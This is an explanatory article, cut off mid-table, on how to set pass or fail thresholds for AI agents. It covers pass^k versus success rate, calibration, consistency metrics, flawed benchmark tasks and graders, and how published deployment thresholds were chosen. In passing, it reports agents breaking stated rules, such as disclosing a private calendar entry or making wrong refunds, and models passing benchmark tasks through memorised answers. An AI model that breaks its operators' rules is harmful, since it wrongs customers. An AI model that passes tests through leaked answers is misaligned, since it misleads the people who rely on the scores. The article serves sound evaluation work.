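# Choosing pass or fail thresholds for AI agents, and why the best benchmark score is not a deployment standard

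## What agent reliability metrics measure and what a threshold decides

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task in several steps with tools, together with the software that runs it. This software, called the harness, gives the model its tools, instructions and memory. For example, a system that looks up a shop order, checks the refund policy, pays the refund and writes to the customer is an agent, but a chatbot that only explains the policy is not. The same model can do much better in one harness than in another. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) measured OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 65.3% in one harness and 55.4% in another, on the same 100 everyday tasks.

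Researchers test agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, each with a procedure for deciding whether an attempt succeeded. A run is one attempt by an agent at one task. Organisations use the resulting scores to decide whether an agent may do real work. They need a threshold to do this, which is the value of a metric that separates pass from fail, and it cannot account for anything the metric does not measure.

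*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer service agents at simulated help desks for a shop and an airline. A language model plays the customer, and the agent must follow a written policy while it changes records in a database. At the end, a program checks that the database matches the one correct final state and that the agent's replies contained the required information. The run scores 1 if both checks pass and 0 otherwise. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can score 1 and still break the policy, for example by processing a return without asking the customer to confirm it.

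### Success in one run and in several

An agent's success rate on a task is the share of its runs that meet the task's success criterion, or c/n if c of n runs succeed. Its success rate on a benchmark is the average of its success rates on all the tasks.

An agent's score depends a good deal on the grading criteria. In one ShellBench task, the agent must choose a restaurant that four people can reach, afford and eat at, and name the files it based the choice on. A run passes only if it meets all nine criteria. Of 531 runs, 522 picked the right restaurant but only 152 passed; 331 failed solely because they did not name the required sources. When Koc and colleagues rescored the benchmark without the criteria on sources and outdated information, GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 62.5% to 74.7% for the same work. The relevant score depends on whether the user needs the agent to meet those criteria.

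Two further metrics describe repeated runs. Let p be the agent's true probability of success on one task, and suppose that runs are independent. Then:

- pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds
- pass^k = pᵏ, the probability that all k runs succeed

The metric pass@k suits code generation, where automatic tests can pick a good attempt out of k. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k for work like customer service, where each customer gets the result of a single run. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) describes pass^k as a pessimistic bound on what an agent can do.

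Testers do not know p. They know that c of n runs succeeded, and from this they can estimate both metrics without bias. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k runs out of n, with C(c, k) equal to zero when c is smaller than k. For one task:

- estimate of pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)
- estimate of pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

A hypothetical agent that handles refund requests for an online shop succeeds in four of five runs at one request. Four of the ten ways to choose three of those runs contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 0.4. Cubing the observed success rate instead gives 0.8³, or about 0.51. This estimate is higher because cubing in effect can draw the same successful run more than once. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) show in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that this method overestimates on average whenever p is strictly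 between 0 and 1 and k is above 1.

The benchmark's pass^k is the average of these per-task estimates. Averaging the tasks' success rates first and then raising the result to the power k gives a different quantity, often a very different one.

### Why the average success rate to the power k is wrong

Koc and colleagues ran every task three times at each combination of harness and reasoning effort. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 62.5% of runs. If each run independently had that chance of success, all three would succeed in 0.625³ of cases, or 24.4%. All three actually succeeded in 48.8% of cases, twice as many.

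Differences between tasks explain the gap. The model succeeded at least once in 75.1% of task settings, where a setting is one task in one harness at one effort level. It succeeded in all three runs in 48.8% of settings, failed all three in 24.9%, and had mixed results in only 26.3%. The agent can therefore do about half of this work dependably but can hardly do about a quarter of it. If every setting had the same 62.5% chance of success, about 5% would have failed all three runs and 70% would have had mixed results.

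The average of pᵏ over tasks is never smaller than the kth power of the average p, and for k above 1 the two are equal only if p is the same for every task. For k = 2, the difference is the variance of p across tasks. For example, suppose the refund agent always succeeds on unopened goods and never on orders paid with two cards, and the test contains equal numbers of each. Its success rate and its pass^3 are both 50%, while the cube of its success rate is only 12.5%.

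The cube of the average success rate gives the chance that an agent completes three tasks drawn independently at random, with one run at each. A shop can use it to estimate how often three unrelated customers in a row will all get correct service, but needs pass^3 to estimate how often the same request, made three times, will be handled correctly all three times.

The ShellBench figure pools five harnesses and three effort levels, and that mix alone could produce a gap, but the gap is just as wide within a single harness. The automatic grader, a language model, also varies. When Koc and colleagues had it grade the same 40 pieces of work several times, it gave conflicting grades to six. Some of the mixed results may therefore come from the grader.

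The gap widens as k grows. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) ran agents 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as refunds, booking changes and insurance claims.

| Agent and benchmark | k | Success rate | Success rate to the power k | Reported pass^k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, ShellBench, all harnesses | 3 | 62.5% | 24.4% | 48.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra, ShellBench, Codex harness only | 3 | 64.7% | 27.1% | 54.7% |
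| GPT-4o, τ-bench retail | 8 | about 61% | about 2% | about 25% |
| Claude Opus 5, Li and colleagues | 20 | 66.5% | 0.03% | 47.5% |
| Kimi-K3, Li and colleagues | 20 | 57.4% | under 0.01% | 17.6% |

Li and colleagues used the shortcut estimate for each task, which makes their pass^20 figures somewhat high. For example, a task with 19 successes in 20 runs counts as 0.36, while the unbiased estimate is zero. Even so, the last two rows show the risk of setting a threshold on the success rate alone. Claude Opus 5 and Kimi-K3 are 9 points apart on single runs and 30 points apart on 20 out of 20.

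Training can also improve one metric while barely changing another. Milletarì and Kundu compared the open model Qwen3.8-27B before and after further training on tasks of this kind. The success rate and the estimates of pass^k rose in all five business areas, while pass@20 hardly changed. Training mostly made the model more consistent at tasks it could already sometimes do.

### Broken rules and stated confidence

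The violation rate is the share of runs in which the agent breaks a stated rule, whether or not it finishes the task. None of the metrics above measures this. Across all 53,100 ShellBench runs, 15.7% failed at least one safety criterion, compared with 9.4% of GPT-6 Astra's runs. Even among the 26,151 runs that met every correctness criterion, 2,589 (9.9%) failed a safety criterion, for instance by disclosing a private calendar entry in a reply.

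These percentages partly measure completeness. Among the tasks marked for public release, the safety criterion that agents failed most often requires a plan to cover a child's school pickup, and an answer that does not mention the pickup fails it. Human annotators rechecked a sample of the grader's decisions on safety criteria and confirmed 81 of 84 passes but only 10 of 17 fails. The sample is small, but it suggests that the true violation rate may be lower than the published one.

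An agent can also state how confident it is in its result, and a person can then check the doubtful cases. Whether this helps depends on two properties. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual success: of the runs where the agent states 80%, about 80% should succeed. Discrimination is the ability to give successes higher confidence than failures. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, compute them as follows, with c for the stated confidence in a result and y for its outcome, 1 or 0:

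- Calibration = 1 − Σ (n_b/N) × |average y − average c|, summed over groups b of results with similar confidence, where n_b is the size of the group and N the total
- Discrimination = the share of all success–failure pairs in which the success has the higher confidence
- Brier score = 1 − the average of (c − y)², which rewards both properties at once

A discrimination score of 0.5 is what guessing would achieve, and 1 means the agent's confidence perfectly separates successful runs from failed ones. Princeton's *Methodology* page for the study counts a tie in confidence as half. If the refund agent succeeds in 70% of runs and states 70% confidence every time, its calibration is a perfect 1 but its discrimination is 0.5. The shop could trust the 70% figure but couldn't use it to choose which refunds to check.

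### The Princeton reliability study

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University combined these ideas in the broadest measurement of agent reliability discussed here. They took four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and defined twelve metrics, each scored from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

| Dimension | Metric | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average over tasks of (2p − 1)², with p the observed success rate on the task |
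| Consistency | Trajectory, by distribution | 1 − average difference between runs in the mix of actions |
| Consistency | Trajectory, by sequence | 1 − average difference between runs in the order of actions |
| Consistency | Resource | exp(−V), with V the average relative variation in cost, time and similar |
| Robustness | Fault | Success rate under injected tool failures ÷ normal success rate, at most 1 |
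| Robustness | Environment | The same ratio under changed data formats and tool interfaces |
| Robustness | Prompt | The same ratio under reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | As above |
| Predictability | Discrimination | As above |
| Predictability | Brier score | As above |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks without a violation |
| Safety | Harm severity | 1 − average severity where a violation occurs (low 0.25, medium 0.5, high 1) |

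The study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid 2026. The tasks came from two benchmarks: 165 from GAIA, which requires web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench that earlier researchers had verified. Each agent attempted each task five times. Further runs used five rewordings of each instruction, tool failures injected with a probability of 20%, and altered data formats. The agent rated its own confidence after finishing each task, and a language model judged violations.

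Outcome consistency was low to modest for every model, and the newest did not reliably do better. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action from run to run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, which Rabanser and colleagues attribute to the larger models having more ways to reach a solution. Most models were robust to tool failures and changed formats, but many did worse when the request was reworded. This is the more worrying weakness for a refund desk, because customers phrase similar complaints in different ways.

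Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than their predecessors. Recent models also broke rules much less often, and most violations were of low or moderate severity. The most common violation on τ-bench was a wrong charge or refund.

The study's main finding is that overall reliability rose only slightly over 24 months while accuracy climbed steadily. The direction is credible, but the size of the effect depends on how the overall score is calculated. Consistency makes up a third of the score, and two thirds of the consistency portion measures whether the agent takes similar steps and uses similar resources each time, which may not matter to a customer waiting for a refund. The study also used one harness per benchmark. The newest models it tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude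 Opus 4.7, are older than the leaders in ShellBench.

Agents with equal success rates can behave very differently. An agent that always succeeds on a fixed 60% of tasks and always fails on the rest has an outcome consistency of 1, while an agent with a 60% chance of success on every task has an outcome consistency of (2 × 0.6 − 1)², or 0.04. The first agent is far easier to deploy, because the operator can find out which tasks not to give it. Rabanser and colleagues accept that reliability would need no separate measurement at 100% accuracy, since an agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent, but they point out that no current agent is near that level on realistic benchmarks.

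A threshold on consistency alone is not enough either. If an agent fails every run, p is 0 for every task, so the same formula gives (2 × 0 − 1)² = 1, the top score. If the agent also states zero confidence each time, its calibration and Brier score are 1 as well, and if it never touches a record, it will probably break few rules. A shop that required 0.9 on all of these metrics but set no threshold for the success rate could admit an agent that has never paid a refund. The success rate isn't enough by itself because it doesn't measure violations or the spread across tasks. A usable standard therefore needs several metrics, each with its own threshold.

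A threshold also needs to specify the formulas behind its metrics. Princeton's web page still gives an earlier formula for outcome consistency, which Rabanser and colleagues corrected in the published paper. With five runs per task, a task with four successes scores 0 under the earlier formula and 0.36 under the corrected one. A requirement of "outcome consistency above 0.3" would reject or admit the same agent depending on which formula the tester used.

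### Ceilings and thresholds

The observed ceiling is the best score any agent has recorded on a benchmark. On ShellBench, that could be 62.5% (the best model averaged over harnesses), 65.3% (the best pairing of model and harness), or 67.3% (the best pairing at its highest effort). The attainable ceiling is the best score that correct work could earn. Faulty tasks or graders can put it well below 100%, and 24 of τ-bench's 50 original airline tasks were faulty.

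Both ceilings describe a test, while a threshold is a decision about what to accept. A threshold is validated when reasons and evidence show that agents that pass it perform acceptably in a named deployment. Rabanser and colleagues recommend minimum levels of consistency and safety before an agent leaves a pilot, but they don't propose values. Princeton's *Key Findings* page adds that the levels should rise with autonomy, since 90% success with unpredictable failures may be enough for an assistant whose work a person reviews, but not for an agent that acts alone.

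A threshold can be norm-referenced, meaning it depends on how others score, or criterion-referenced, meaning it depends on what the job requires. Driving tests are criterion-referenced, so everyone who drives safely passes, whether that is all of the day's candidates or none. If an examiner instead licensed the best ten candidates each day, the threshold would be norm-referenced, and unsafe drivers would get licenses whenever fewer than ten candidates drove safely.

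"Use whichever agent leads the benchmark" is a norm-referenced rule, which judges agents against each other. Applied to ShellBench, it admits an agent that fails more than a third of its runs. Next year it will admit a better agent, even though the work will not have changed. Comparing agents still helps a buyer choose among those that meet the requirement, and it shows when no available agent does. In that case the buyer has to narrow the job, add human checking or wait, because lowering the requirement to match the leader would turn it back into a ranking.

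### The two errors

A threshold sorts agents by their test results, but what matters is how they perform on the job. A bad agent can pass the test and then perform unacceptably, and a good agent can fail it even though it would have done the work well. At the refund desk, a bad agent pays money to the wrong people or refuses customers who are owed it. Rejecting a good agent means slower service and the continued cost of having people do work the agent could have done.

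If the shop keeps the same test, a higher threshold will keep out more bad agents but also more good ones, and a lower threshold will let in more of both. The shop can find wrong refunds through complaints and its accounts, but it has no record of the work a rejected agent would have done. An organisation that learns only from the mistakes it can see will therefore tend to raise its thresholds.

A better test can reduce both errors, passing a bad agent and failing a good one. Some errors come from luck in a small number of runs, some from test tasks that do not resemble the job, and some from the grader. For example, in a sample of individual ShellBench criteria that people also judged, the automatic grader passed 12 of the 76 that people failed, which makes an agent look better than it is and can help a bad one pass. It also failed 16 of the 202 that people passed, which can keep a good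 agent from passing.

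## What the best published score on a benchmark shows

The best score on a benchmark may be below 100% because no agent can yet do the remaining tasks, but also because those tasks are faulty, the grader rejects correct work, or the harness limits the model. Scores can also be too high if the grader passes wrong work or the model saw the answers in training. Any of these problems can affect a published score, so the best score alone does not show how much of the work agents can do.

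*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist for such faults. A benchmark has task validity if an agent can solve its tasks exactly when the agent has the ability being tested, and outcome validity if the grader passes all successful runs and no others. Of the ten popular agent benchmarks Zhu and colleagues checked, seven fell short on task validity and seven on outcome validity. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, an agent could score 100% without completing any job.

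Suppose a grader fails a share a of correct runs and passes a share b of incorrect ones. An agent whose true success rate is p then scores, on average:

- observed score = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b

If the refund shop's grader fails 5% of correct runs and passes 10% of incorrect ones, an agent that handles 90% of requests correctly scores 86.5%. A perfect agent scores 95%, and an agent that gets every request wrong scores 10%.

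### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software issues from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets the description of an issue and the code from before the fix, and must write a change to the code, called a patch. It never sees the tests that decide whether the patch passes. OpenAI published this set in August 2024, after software engineers reviewed 1,699 candidate tasks and removed those they found faulty. In the six months to February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI investigated whether the models or the tasks were limiting the score.

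OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports the result. The audit covered the 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they raised. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks:

- In 35.5%, the tests demand details that the description never mentions. One test imports a function called "get_annotation", so a correct patch that gives the function another name fails.
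- In 18.8%, the tests check additional features. One description covers a single mathematical bug, but the tests also cover two others that the original programmers fixed at the same time.
- The remaining 5.1% have other flaws.

The attainable ceiling follows from these figures:

- flawed tasks = 0.594 × 138 ≈ 82
- other tasks = 500 − 82 = 418
- attainable ceiling = 418 / 500 = 83.6%, if honest work never passes a flawed task

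On this estimate, the best score in February 2026 was less than 3 points below the ceiling, rather than the 19 points the raw score suggests.

Flawed tasks also account for a larger share of an agent's failures as the agent improves. If an agent succeeds at half of the 418 other tasks, the flawed ones account for 82 of its 291 failures, or 28%. If it succeeds at 95% of them, the flawed ones account for about 80% of its failures. Most of the gap between a high score and a perfect one may therefore be due to flaws in the benchmark rather than the agent.

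The 83.6% ceiling is a rough estimate. OpenAI describes the flawed tasks as "extremely difficult or impossible", and an agent can honestly pass one that is only difficult, for instance by guessing a function name that fits the project's conventions. If an agent can honestly pass a share q of the flawed tasks, the ceiling is (418 + 82q) / 500, or 91.8% when q is one half.

OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks. Because o3 solved these consistently, their tests must accept some patches, but the tests may reject other correct patches or accept wrong ones. The 59.4% flaw rate can't be extended to these tasks because OpenAI picked the 138 audited tasks for their difficulty. Applied to all 500 tasks, that rate would give 297 flawed tasks and a ceiling of about 41%, far below what agents have already scored.

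### Scores above the estimated ceiling

Later models went well past 83.6%. In April 2026 Anthropic reported 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview, averaged over five runs, compared with 80.8% for its earlier Claude Opus 4.6. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, lists 88.6% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 95.0% for Claude Fable 5. Even if these models passed all 418 other tasks, they must also have passed many of the flawed ones:

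| Model | Score | Tasks passed out of 500 | Minimum number of flawed tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8% | 404 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 443 | 25 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9% | 469.5 | 51.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.0% | 475 | 57 |

Either most of the 82 flawed tasks were solvable, or the models had information that the descriptions leave out. Direct evidence shows that models sometimes have such information. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests require a parameter, "edit_only", that the description does not clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning shows that it had memorized the parameter from the release notes of a later version of the software.

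OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about each task for up to 15 turns. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's identification number.

Anthropic also found signs of memorisation but concluded that it does not explain the improvement. A Claude model compared each patch with the original fix and estimated the probability of memorisation. Anthropic then rescored the models without the suspicious tasks, at many levels of strictness. At the main level, which removed 8–15% of the tasks in each of three related benchmarks, Claude Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points.

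This is good evidence that the newer model is better than the older one, but weaker evidence that 93.9% is the right level, because the check mainly looks for copied code and comments. A model that has memorized only that "edit_only" exists can write its own code around it without being detected. The part of the score that comes from such memorization is worthless to a company with private software, since no model has been trained on the release notes for the company's next version.

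### Wrong patches and tied leaders

The tests also pass some incorrect patches. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, examined the 30 best entries on the official SWE-bench Verified leaderboard in September 2026, using results from an earlier project that had rechecked the entries' patches with stronger tests. Those tests rejected 17.7% of the median agent's passing patches (range 10.8% to 23.2%). At the median rate, an agent that passed 396 of the 500 tasks would have about 326 good patches, which would lower its score from 79% to 65%. Dong, Zhan and Hu treat the stronger tests as correct, although these could also be too strict in places.

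On the same benchmark, some tests reject correct patches and others accept wrong ones. The first error lowers the score and the second raises it, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

They are also larger than the differences between leading agents. The top ten entries lie within 3.6 points of each other, and none of the 45 pairs differs significantly. The stronger tests reverse the order of 8 of the 18 neighbouring pairs in the top 30 that were not originally tied, but removing the same share of passes at random reverses about as many. First place is therefore weak evidence that an agent is better than its closest rivals, and the highest of many noisy scores is usually somewhat too high.

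Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the leaders' scores become statistically indistinguishable. This can happen while each agent still fails many of the tasks. The top ten agents on SWE-bench Verified each solve only 76–80% of the tasks, although together they solve 91%.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, examined where the results overlap, using data from the same leaderboard a month earlier. The top ten agents all solved the same 285 tasks and all failed the same 51, so they differed on only 164. In a typical pair of leading agents, the stronger one solved 93.5% of the tasks the weaker one solved, compared with 77.4% expected by chance. Adding a second agent to cover the first one's failures therefore helps less than the scores suggest. The two leaders each solve 396 tasks alone and 414 together.

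Some of the shared failures reflect real difficulty. Before any of these agents existed, engineers estimated how long each task would take a person. They expected 33% of the 51 unsolved tasks to take over an hour, and 49% of the 285 solved ones to take under 15 minutes. Liu and colleagues conclude that faulty tasks are not the main reason agents fail the same tasks. The estimates show that harder tasks go unsolved more often, but they cannot rule out faulty tasks, because a large fix may also come with more tests that could be wrong.

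### Errors in other benchmarks

The customer service benchmark τ-bench had worse faults. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) read the records of 13 agents' runs and found faults in 25 of the benchmark's 50 airline tasks, many of which another team had found independently. In nine tasks the expected answer contradicted the airline's policy, in eight the simulated customer's instructions were ambiguous, and in eight the database or the grading had errors. Removing these tasks raised the average pass^5 from 20.8% to 40.0%. This implies that agents passed a faulty task all five times in under 2% of cases, and that the faulty tasks accounted for about 62% of the cases in which an agent did not pass all five times.

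The same benchmark also gave agents credit for doing nothing. Some of its customers ask for things the policy forbids, such as changing a ticket that can't be changed, and the database should then stay as it was. Zhu and colleagues showed that an agent that returns empty replies scores 38% on the airline tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o. *Veritas* (2026), a study of automatic graders, reports that an agent that does nothing still earns full marks on 23 airline tasks in the successor, τ²-bench. A refund shop faces the same risk if its test includes many requests that the agent should refuse, unless its grader also checks that the customer got a correct explanation.

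Several other audits found errors at rates that vary widely:

| Audit | What it examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* | Tasks from many benchmarks | Critical problems in over 25.7% |
| Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* | 150 failed runs on five benchmarks for web and desktop work | 15.3% of the failures were not the agent's fault |
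| OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* | 731 tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified | About 30% broken |

Wang and colleagues found that removing the problem tasks raised average scores on SWE-bench Verified by 9.9% and changed the order of the models. Of the 15.3% that Dong, Ma and colleagues report, 10.7 percentage points were cases where the grader rejected acceptable work, and 4.7 were cases where nobody could have completed the task, for example because it required reporting the battery level of a machine without a battery. The rate ranged from none of 24 failures on WorkArena, which checks records in business software, to 21.7% on WebArena. The audit covered only failed runs, so it could not find undeserved passes.

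### The harness and the time limit

A model's score also depends on its harness. Liu and colleagues found nine leaderboard entries that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet in different harnesses. The weakest solved 168 tasks and the strongest 317, a difference of 29.8 points. The top 30 entries span only 8.8 points. Teams choose their model and harness together and put in different amounts of work, so the harness may not explain the entire difference.

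CORE-Bench requires an agent to rerun the code of a published scientific paper and report the results. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 in two harnesses at the same reasoning effort. It scored 94.9% in one and 51.3% in the other, where Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100%. A buyer who changes either the model or the harness behind a leading score may therefore get a much lower one.

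Time limits also affect scores. Claude Mythos Preview scored 82% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. Anthropic measured 92.1% with repaired tasks and about four times as much time. According to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, Epoch AI upgraded its harness, test environments and token limits in February 2026, and the models it retested scored significantly higher.

These differences partly explain why one benchmark can have several "best" scores at once. In July 2026 the top score on the official SWE-bench Verified leaderboard was still 79.2%, three months after Anthropic had reported 93.9%. Teams submit to the leaderboard voluntarily, and its entries date from 2023 to 2025.

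### What a saturated benchmark can still measure

Developers usually respond to saturation with a harder benchmark. Nadgir and colleagues argue that this wastes information and use CORE-Bench to show what else researchers can measure once success rates have converged.

Strong agents expose faults in the benchmark itself. Nadgir and colleagues found errors in 15 of the benchmark's 45 hardest tasks and shortcuts in 20, such as a result that the agent could read from an existing file without running any code. Weaker agents had rarely got far enough to reveal these problems. The high scores were not just a product of the shortcuts, since the best agent still scored 100% on a corrected version with 39 tasks, and the leading agents again came close to the maximum on 19 new tasks, mostly from other scientific fields.

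Agents with similar success rates still differed in consistency and cost. Across five agents, 93% of runs succeeded, but the agents' average stated confidence was only 32.1%. Their confidence was also no better than guessing at separating successes from failures.

The last test was a small randomised experiment with 20 papers, in which participants who worked with an agent reproduced results about twice as fast as those who worked alone. The true gain may be larger, because a fifth of the unaided attempts reached the three-hour limit. An organisation that wants an assistant for its staff learns more from this experiment than from the difference between scores of 97% and 100%.

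Agents that pass the same test can also differ greatly in quality. In one Terminal-Bench task, the agent must speed up a slow database query. The test measures the running time but records only whether it is below a limit. Dong, Zhan and Hu reran 13 tasks of this sort and kept the measurements. On a task about investment portfolios, three models passed on every run, but the median speedup was 10.9-fold for one model and 1.3-fold for the others. Among six agents tied at the top of Terminal-Bench 2.0, the number of tokens (the units of text a model processes) used per run differed by a factor of 7.3.

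Raising the pass mark on the same tasks can separate some of the strongest models but leave most weaker ones indistinguishable. When Dong, Zhan and Hu regraded programming contests against the winner's score instead of the median contestant's, they could tell some of the newest models apart, but 89% of the earlier models scored zero. They recommend a graded score that can go higher than the reference solution's. Whether an organisation should use a pass mark or a graded score depends on the job. Extra speed is of no use if a query only has to finish within a second, but it may be worth a great deal if the organisation pays for computing time.

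### Thresholds tied to the best score

Suppose a company buys only coding agents that score within 5 points of the best result on SWE-bench Verified. This rule would have required a score of 69.9% in August 2025, 75.9% in February 2026 and 88.9% in April. Claude Opus 4.6, at 80.8%, would have qualified in February and failed in April, although neither the agent nor the company's software had changed. The April threshold was based on the score of Claude Mythos Preview, which the company could not have bought because Anthropic did not release it to the public.

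Switching to a newer benchmark does not help for long. In February 2026, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. The best score on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reports that OpenAI withdrew the recommendation on July 8.

OpenAI's engineers had judged 34.1% of the tasks broken. For 9.4% of all tasks, the most common complaint was that the tests were too weak, which makes a task easier to pass. If the flaws in the other 24.7% always blocked correct work, the highest possible score would be about 75%. The best score is already above that, so some of these tasks must be passable, either with or without knowledge of the answer, as with SWE-bench Verified.

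Repairing a benchmark also changes the highest score an agent can reach on it. A company that had set its threshold at the average pass^5 on τ-bench's airline tasks would have had to double it after Kirgis and colleagues removed the faulty tasks, even though its customers' requests hadn't changed.

### What a ceiling is good for

The best published scores can help an organisation notice, before it spends months on trials, that it has set a requirement no agent on the market meets. If the best agents succeed in two thirds of runs on tasks much like the organisation's own, it should reconsider a plan that relies on 99% success without human checks. A high score also shows that at least one agent has done this kind of work under known conditions.

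The best published score on a benchmark proves that an organisation could reach that level, but only if the grader is sound, the agent did not already know the answers, and the organisation can get the same model and harness at a price it can afford. A low best score is weaker evidence of what agents cannot do, because it may reflect an old model or a bad test.

ELT-Bench shows that a low published score can greatly underestimate what agents can achieve. Its agents must load data from various sources into a warehouse and then transform it into tables for analysis. In the original study, an agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded at 37% of the loading tasks and 1% of the transformations, which suggested that automation was a long way off. In *ELT-Bench-Verified*, Zanoli, Giovannini and colleagues (2026) kept the harness but replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and success rose to 96%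 for loading and 22.66% for transformation.

They then audited 81 tasks in which the agent had produced tables but failed, and found at least one benchmark error in 82.7% of them, though such errors explained only a third of the incorrect columns. After they corrected the grading and removed 30 unreliable columns, the same agent's transformation score rose to 32.51%. An organisation that had ruled out automatic loading because of the original 37% would have been wrong after a single change of model, but ruling out unsupervised transformation would still have been right after the corrections.

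Checking a benchmark before relying on its top score can be inexpensive. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes an automatic audit that covered 50 complex biology tasks for under $15. On another scientific benchmark, the audit found 12 problems that the benchmark's creators confirmed, including some that made tasks unsolvable.

An organisation can also measure for itself the best result that an agent can currently reach. *τ^τ-Bench* (2026), which tests how well AI developers build customer service agents, lists for each task the best result that an expert-built agent achieved in the same category. The results for the banking tasks include 98.1% and 68.4%, which support a demand for 95% in the first case but not in the second. The refund shop could have its best engineers build an agent and test it on past requests. If that agent handles 92% correctly and the shop needs 97%, the shop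 knows that it cannot yet leave the whole job to an agent, though people who check the agent's work may catch some of the remaining errors. The shop still needs 97% because that figure comes from the cost of wrong refunds.

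## Where the thresholds now in use come from

The four published sets of thresholds below are round numbers, and some of the people who published them say so. Unlike the refund shop's 97%, they were not derived from the cost of errors. Before adopting one, an organisation needs to know who set it, what loss it is meant to prevent, and whether agents that passed did better in use than agents that failed. None of the four comes with evidence on the last point.

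### IBM's 85 points

AssetOpsBench tests agents on the maintenance of industrial equipment, mainly the chillers and air handling units that cool large buildings. An agent might have to use sensor readings, a list of known faults and old work orders to find out why a chiller is losing efficiency. IBM researchers built the benchmark and published results on Hugging Face in *AssetOpsBench* (2026). GPT-4.1 scored highest of the four models listed, with 68.2 for planning and 72.4 for execution. According to a note under the results, no model reached 85 points, "which is the threshold for deployment readiness".

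The announcement gives no reason for this number. It lists six criteria, such as task completion and hallucination rate, but no rule for combining them into one score. It also doesn't specify whether an agent needs 85 in planning, execution or both. It names no specific loss, but warns that operators may act on false information because agents often claim to have finished work that they have not. A combined score might not prevent this, since an agent could make up for false claims with high marks on other criteria.

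The paper *AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) does not mention the 85-point mark. It reports that no model completed more than 70% of the tasks and that results differed widely between kinds of equipment. Completion was only 26.7% on 15 extra tasks about compressor faults in a metro train, but nearly perfect on 42 tasks from a system in live use. A single mark for all industrial maintenance would therefore be too crude even if IBM had derived it. The models tested are also much older than today's best ones, so their scores do not show that current agents would score below 85.

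A public competition on the benchmark shows how much the meaning of a mark depends on the scoring. Patel, Shyalika and colleagues (2026), in *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge*, explain that the organisers tested each entry on 11 public tasks and 11 hidden ones. The published scores are multiples of one eleventh, so an entry could score 81.8 or 90.9 but nothing in between, and a mark of 85 would really have meant 10 tasks out of 11. The final ranking used a weighted sum:

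- track score = 0.6 × public score + 0.3 × hidden score + 0.1 × text-match score

The first two scores ran from 0 to 100, but the third ran from 0 to 1 by mistake, so a perfect entry would have earned about 90 points, and 85 would have been 94% of the maximum. IBM does not say whether its 85 points were on this score or another.

Public scores also predicted hidden scores poorly. Across the 13 execution entries, the rank correlation was −0.13, which is indistinguishable from zero in such a small group, and the entry with the highest public score fell from 72.7 to a hidden score of 45.5. The correlation was higher for planning, at 0.69 across 20 entries.

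Since no listed model passed, nobody can compare how agents that passed and agents that failed performed later. In another paper, *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, the benchmark's lead researcher and others (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) concede that they have no data linking their rankings to outcomes in real use, such as false alarms or how often operators override the agent. The 85-point threshold has spread anyway, and SoftwareSeni, a company blog, calls it "the central metric" of the benchmark.

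### Microsoft's thresholds by level of risk

Copilot Studio is Microsoft's tool for building agents. In its documentation, Microsoft gives example thresholds for four levels of risk:

| Type of agent | Safety and compliance | Core business | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk internal tool; people review all outputs | 90% | 75% | 65% |
| Medium-risk, customer-facing; errors are recoverable | 95% | 85% | 75% |
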